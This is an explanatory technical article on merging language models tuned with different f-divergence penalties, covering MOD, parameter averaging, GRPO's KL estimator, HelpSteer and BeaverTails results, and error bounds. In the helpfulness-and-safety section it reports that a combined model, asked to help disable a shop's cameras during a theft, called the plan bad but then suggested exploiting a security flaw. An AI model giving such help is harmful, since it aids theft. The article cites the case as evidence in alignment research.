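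Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, use f to measure how far apart good and bad responses are. For comparison data, their loss is

−E_chosen[g(β log u)] + E_rejected[f*(g(β log u))],

where f* is the convex conjugate of f and g is an increasing function that they choose for each f. They prove that the optimum is proportional to π_ref exp(h/β), with h = g^(−1)(f′(t)), where t is the probability of a response among chosen responses divided by its probability among rejected ones. Substituting their choices of g shows that h is log t, up to a constant, for both KL divergences and Jensen-Shannon, and half of log t for the Hellinger divergence. Four different labels thus lead to the same policy, apart from the scale of β.

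This policy has the reverse KL form, so the log-linear rule combines such models correctly for the scores h_i. But h is not the annotators' reward. If a prompt has only two responses and annotators always compare them, log t differs between them by twice the reward difference. If annotators instead compare each response with a large pool of others that have similar rewards, log t differs between two responses by about the reward difference. The user's weights may therefore favor an objective only because of how its developers collected comparisons.

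f-GRPO applies the same idea to scalar rewards without comparisons. In each round it separates responses into those above and below the current average reward. With the recommended g, the ideal update removes the below-average responses entirely, and repeated rounds leave only the responses with the highest reward. As with chi-squared, the final probabilities then show nothing about how much worse the other responses were, so no rule can reliably combine models trained to that point. Real training stops earlier, but the probabilities may still be a poor guide to the rewards.

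A penalty that developers describe as reverse KL may act as forward KL in training. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this may have happened by accident in GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt. GRPO usually estimates the penalty as r − log r − 1, where r = π_ref/π. Averaged over samples from π, this equals the reverse KL. But if training differentiates the estimate while treating the samples as fixed, the average gradient is −E_(π_ref)[∇ log π], which is the gradient of the forward KL. Since GRPO applies the penalty at each token, the forward KL rule on next-token ratios may be the right one for models trained this way, even though their documentation suggests the log-linear rule.

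## What has been tested, and what happens when the models are imperfect?

The only published tests of combining models tuned with divergences other than reverse KL appear to be two experiments by Shi and colleagues, one with two objectives and one with three. Both experiments used f-DPO models tuned with reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon, and the alpha-divergences at α = 0.3 and α = 0.5. In both, Shi and colleagues dropped the normalizing constant and chose tokens greedily.

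### Parameter averaging as a baseline

The main baseline was *rewarded soups*, which averages the models' parameters instead of their probabilities. The merged model has parameters Σ_i w_i θ_i, where θ_i are the parameters of model i. It takes no more compute to run than a single model, but the models must share an architecture and a starting point. MOD only requires them to share a tokenizer.

If the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters gives the log-linear rule for the next token. But Shi and colleagues prove that under reverse KL and almost every other f-divergence, there are networks and rewards for which no weighted average of the parameters gives the optimal policy.

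In the reverse KL example with three responses, averaging the parameters with weights λ_1, λ_2 and λ_3 gives the responses scores of λ_1², λ_2² and λ_3². A user with weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 needs scores that rise in steps of 1/3. Scores of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 would require λ values of 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to 1.39 instead of 1. Raising all three scores equally only makes the sum of the λ values larger.

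They also show that parameter averaging can be fragile, using two T5-large models tuned for relevance and factuality. In the last two layers of one model, they reversed the signs of two attention matrices that the network multiplies together. The signs cancel, so the model's output stayed the same, but parameter averaging went from roughly matching MOD to performing clearly worse. Ordinary tuning from a shared starting point is unlikely to flip signs like this.

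In practice, parameter averaging is competitive with MOD. Shi and colleagues also tuned Llama-2-7B models with PPO, under reverse KL, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. MOD had a higher weighted reward than parameter averaging at seven of ten weightings, including equal weights (0.44 against 0.39). Parameter averaging scored higher at the other three, including the two with the most weight on helpfulness.

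### Two objectives: helpfulness and safety

For the first f-DPO experiment, Shi and colleagues used Alpaca-7B as the reference policy and trained on 10,000 comparisons from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. For each divergence, they trained one model on judgments of which response was better and another on judgments of which was safer. They then combined the two models with different weights and generated responses of up to 200 tokens to 200 validation prompts. Two public models released with the BeaverTails project scored the responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

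When Shi and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other, MOD generally did better than parameter averaging under all four divergences. Under reverse KL, they also ran MODPO, which retrains for each weighting and did slightly better than MOD.

One sample response shows a possible compromise between a helpful model and a safe one at α = 0.3 with equal weights. A user asks for help disabling a shop's security cameras during a theft. The helpful model's response begins "That's a great idea!" and the safe model refuses. The combined model's response calls the plan "a really bad idea" but then suggests looking for a security flaw to exploit. One response is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the weak veto at this α, where the combined score can be up to ten times the lower of the two models' probabilities.

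### Three objectives: HelpSteer

The second experiment used Mistral-7B, which Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated on several attributes. For each divergence, they trained three f-DPO models, one each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. They stopped training after three epochs to test MOD on models that had not reached their optimum. They combined the models with equal weights, and a public reward model scored responses to 200 validation prompts on the three objectives plus correctness and coherence. The table gives the averages over all five attributes.

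| Penalty used in tuning | MOD | Best single model | Mean of the three models | Parameter averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 59.52 | 58.95 | 58.15 | 57.78 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 59.41 | 58.48 | 57.91 | 57.59 |
| Alpha, α = 0.3 | 56.02 | 57.19 | 55.90 | 54.43 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 56.39 | 56.85 | 55.77 | 51.71 |

MOD beat parameter averaging in every comparison. It also beat the best single model under reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon, but not under either alpha-divergence. The pattern is the same when the average includes only the three attributes the models were tuned for.

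Under the alpha-divergences, MOD scores higher than parameter averaging largely because its answers are longer and more complex. At α = 0.3, MOD scored 44.2 for verbosity against 37.5 for parameter averaging, which did slightly better on correctness and coherence and tied on helpfulness. At α = 0.5, the verbosity scores were 44.5 and 33.6. These scores don't show whether users would prefer the longer answers.

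The experiment also provides little evidence about tradeoffs, because the three models hardly specialized. Across four divergences and three objectives, the model tuned for an objective scored highest on it in five of twelve cases, compared with four expected by chance. Under Jensen-Shannon, no model scored highest on its own objective, and the model tuned for verbosity scored higher on helpfulness than the one tuned for helpfulness.

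Under reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon, MOD scored higher than all three models on every attribute. This looks more like the gain from combining several imperfect attempts at the same task, as in the experiments by Chan and colleagues, than a compromise between conflicting objectives. A compromise would not normally outscore every model on every attribute.

### Which rules the experiments tested

The inference code printed in the appendix uses the log-linear rule for Jensen-Shannon. The Jensen-Shannon results in the table therefore come from models tuned with Jensen-Shannon but combined with the rule for reverse KL, and nobody has tested the Jensen-Shannon rule itself. The code has a branch for forward KL, but Shi and colleagues report no results for it. The code has no branch for Jeffreys.

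So the only combination rule with published results for a divergence other than reverse KL is the power mean, at α = 0.3 and α = 0.5. The code omits the factor 1/α, but this makes no difference here because the decoding was greedy.

MOD beat every individual model in the two rows of the table where it used the log-linear rule, but not in the two where it used the power mean. The difference could come from the rule or the models, since the alpha-divergence models were also weaker on average. Separating these explanations would require applying both rules to the same alpha-divergence models, which Shi and colleagues don't report doing. The experiment would take little compute, as their DPO training runs took about three hours on two GPUs.

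The paper also doesn't report the divergence from π_ref. It argues that MOD doesn't yield a policy to sample from, so it instead gives example responses to show that the output stays close to the reference. The experiments therefore measure reward but not the penalized objective that the rules are meant to maximize.

The numerical problems that led Shi and colleagues to avoid the Jensen-Shannon rule have a fairly simple solution. With ℓ = Σ_i w_i log(1 + π_ref(y)/π_i(y)), the logarithm of the constant-free score is

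log π_ref(y) − log(e^ℓ − 1).

Numerical libraries have accurate functions for log(1 + t) and e^t − 1 when t is tiny. In double precision, these can handle probability ratios up to about e^700. The printed function would also need π_ref as an input.

The forward KL and alpha branches take the logarithm of each weight, so they return an invalid number if any weight is negative. The negative-weight results described earlier must therefore come from the log-linear branch.

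### How much do errors cost under reverse KL?

As shown earlier, an imperfectly tuned model is still exactly optimal for some reward, but that reward differs slightly from the intended one. Combining such models therefore optimizes a slightly wrong weighted reward.

Shi and colleagues' Theorem 4 bounds the loss for reverse KL. Let p_i be the exact optimum for objective i and π_i the model that training produced. Suppose log π_i(y) and log p_i(y) never differ by more than L for any model or response, and that KL(π_ref‖π_i) and KL(π_ref‖p_i) are at most C. The log-linear combination of the π_i then falls short of the best attainable objective by at most

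2 exp(C) · L,

measured in units of β. In slides about the method, Shi and colleagues note that they studied this sensitivity only for KL.

C may not be small, although they describe it as a small constant because tuned models stay close to the reference. It measures the divergence between whole responses, and this divergence tends to grow with response length. At C = 10, the factor exp(C) is about 22,000.

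The factor is unnecessary when the weights are non-negative. Under reverse KL, the error in a response's weighted reward is, apart from a constant, β times the weighted average of the models' log-probability errors, so it is at most βL. These errors can make the best policy look worse by at most βL and the chosen policy look better by at most βL. The loss is therefore at most 2βL, whatever C is.

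For small errors, a tighter bound holds. Let δ(y) be the weighted average of the log-probability errors. The combination is the optimal policy with each probability multiplied by e^(δ(y)) and renormalized, and the loss, in units of β, is the KL divergence between the two. This divergence equals the integral of t · Var_t(δ) from t = 0 to t = 1, where Var_t is the variance under the policy with multipliers e^(tδ(y)). Since δ lies between −L and L, its variance is at most L², so the divergence is at most L²/2. With L = 0.1 and C = 1, the theorem bounds the loss by 0.54β, the direct argument by 0.2β, and this argument by 0.005β.

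The bound on calibration error improves similarly. Shi and colleagues show that errors in the models add at most 4√(exp(C) · L) to the calibration error of the combination. Using L²/2 in the same argument lowers this bound to 2L.

The weakness of all these bounds is L, a maximum over every possible response. An error of 0.01 per token in the same direction adds up to 2 over 200 tokens, and errors on strings unlike the training data could be far larger. The variance of δ is more informative, since the loss is about half of it when errors are small. If three models have independent errors of similar size, equal weights cut the variance to a third. The combination can then be closer to its optimum than the single models are to theirs, which may explain why MOD beat all three HelpSteer models on every attribute under reverse KL.

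### Why errors can cost more under forward KL

If a model's log-probability for a response is off by a small amount ε, f′(u) changes by about u f″(u) · ε, which is ε under reverse KL and ε/u under forward KL. For a response that tuning made a hundred times less likely, a 1% error in its probability shifts the recovered reward by 0.01β under reverse KL, 0.1β at α = 1/2, and about β under forward KL.

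Errors in small probabilities can therefore change the combination a lot. Suppose π_ref gives responses A and B probability 0.5 each. The correct models assign them probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), so with equal weights the best combination is (0.5, 0.5) under either penalty. Now suppose training leaves the first model at (0.989, 0.011).

| Rule | A | B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear, for reverse KL | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.0003β |
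| Exact rule, for forward KL | 0.174 | 0.826 | 0.28β |
| Constant-free rule, for forward KL, renormalized | 0.476 | 0.524 | 0.001β |

The error raises B's weighted reward by about 0.05β under reverse KL and 2.3β under forward KL. The exact rule then takes the difference between two nearly equal numbers, the sum Σ_i w_i/u_i (25.3 for A and 23.0 for B) and the magnitude of the normalizing constant, Z = −22.4. Without Z, the same error changes B's score by only about 10%, so leaving Z out makes the combination much more robust in this example.

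The argument used for reverse KL also gives a bound for the exact forward KL rule. Write T(y) for Σ_i w_i/u_i(y), so that the combined policy is π_ref/(T + Z) and the weighted reward is −βT(y) plus a constant. Log-probability errors of up to L shift T(y) by at most e^L − 1 times the smaller of its correct and incorrect values. The average of T under the combined policy is 1 − Z. If Z is the constant for the correct models and Z′ the constant for the imperfect ones, the loss is therefore at most

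β(e^L − 1)(2 + |Z| + |Z′|)

for non-negative weights. In the example, Z is −24.3 and Z′ is −22.4, so the bound allows a loss of up to 4.9β.

Because T(y) + Z must be positive for every response, |Z| is smaller than the lowest T(y). If some response is at least as likely under every model as under π_ref, T is at most 1 there, so |Z| is below 1. When this holds for both the correct and the imperfect models, the loss is at most 4(e^L − 1)β, about twice the direct bound for reverse KL when L is small. The large losses arise when every response is much less likely under at least one model than under π_ref.

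Large errors cause problems even without Z, because the veto carries them into the combined ratio. Suppose two equally weighted models should both leave a response at its reference probability, but one gets its log-probability wrong by 5. The table gives the constant-free combined ratio, which would be 1 without the error.

| Rule | One model 5 too low | One model 5 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.082 | 12.2 |
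| Jensen-Shannon | 0.061 | 2.4 |
| Alpha, α = 1/2 | 0.023 | 3.4 |
| Forward KL | 0.013 | 2.0 |

Under forward KL, a single model can nearly eliminate a good response by wrongly rejecting it, but can at most double a bad response's score by wrongly favoring it. This asymmetry may suit a safety model. But errors that make a response too unlikely no longer average out across models, which could be one reason MOD gained less under the alpha-divergences in the HelpSteer experiment.

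### Later work

No later study appears to have combined models tuned with an f-divergence penalty other than reverse KL. Chan and colleagues didn't test the harmonic mean, and Wu and colleagues studied only one reward.

Research on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, has also stayed with KL. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply the log-linear rule at each step. Each model's step is a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i², and the weighted product of normal distributions is again normal, with

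1/σ² = Σ_i w_i/σ_i² and μ = σ² Σ_i w_i μ_i/σ_i².

The method was tested on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with one model tuned for matching the prompt and another for aesthetic quality. At equal weights, it scored 0.61 for matching and 0.26 for aesthetics, compared with 0.38 and 0.04 for parameter averaging. The method took 10.1 seconds per image instead of 5.1 because it runs two models.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their combination is exactly optimal for their objective, but that objective assumes the original model will finish the image after each step. Because the same model finishes the image for every reward, the expected rewards can be added, which avoids the error about endings described earlier for token-by-token decoding.

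*DeRaDiff* (2026) also derives its combination for several rewards from the reverse KL optimum, and it uses the same sampler as Zhang and colleagues. *Diffusion Blend* (2025) blends the denoising steps of models tuned for different rewards and was inspired by a KL-based method for language models. Convenience may partly explain the use of reverse KL. A harmonic mean of different normal distributions isn't normal, so the forward KL rule would need a more complicated sampler at each step.

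A sampler for harmonic means does exist, though it predates MOD and has a different purpose. Garipov, De Peuter and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes*, combine diffusion models, and also GFlowNets, which build objects such as molecules piece by piece. They start from an equal mixture of two models p_1 and p_2. Given a sample x, the probability that it came from the first model is p_1(x)/(p_1(x) + p_2(x)). Conditioning the mixture on two independent judgments of the same sample, one naming each model, gives

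p(x) ∝ p_1(x) p_2(x)/(p_1(x) + p_2(x)).

This is the harmonic mean, which is also what the constant-free forward KL rule gives with equal weights. Garipov and colleagues sample from it by training a classifier to tell the models apart and using it to steer each step. They test the method on images and molecules. Their derivation uses no reference policy or forward KL penalty, so their results show that sampling from a harmonic mean is feasible, but they don't show how well it trades off the rewards of models tuned with forward KL.
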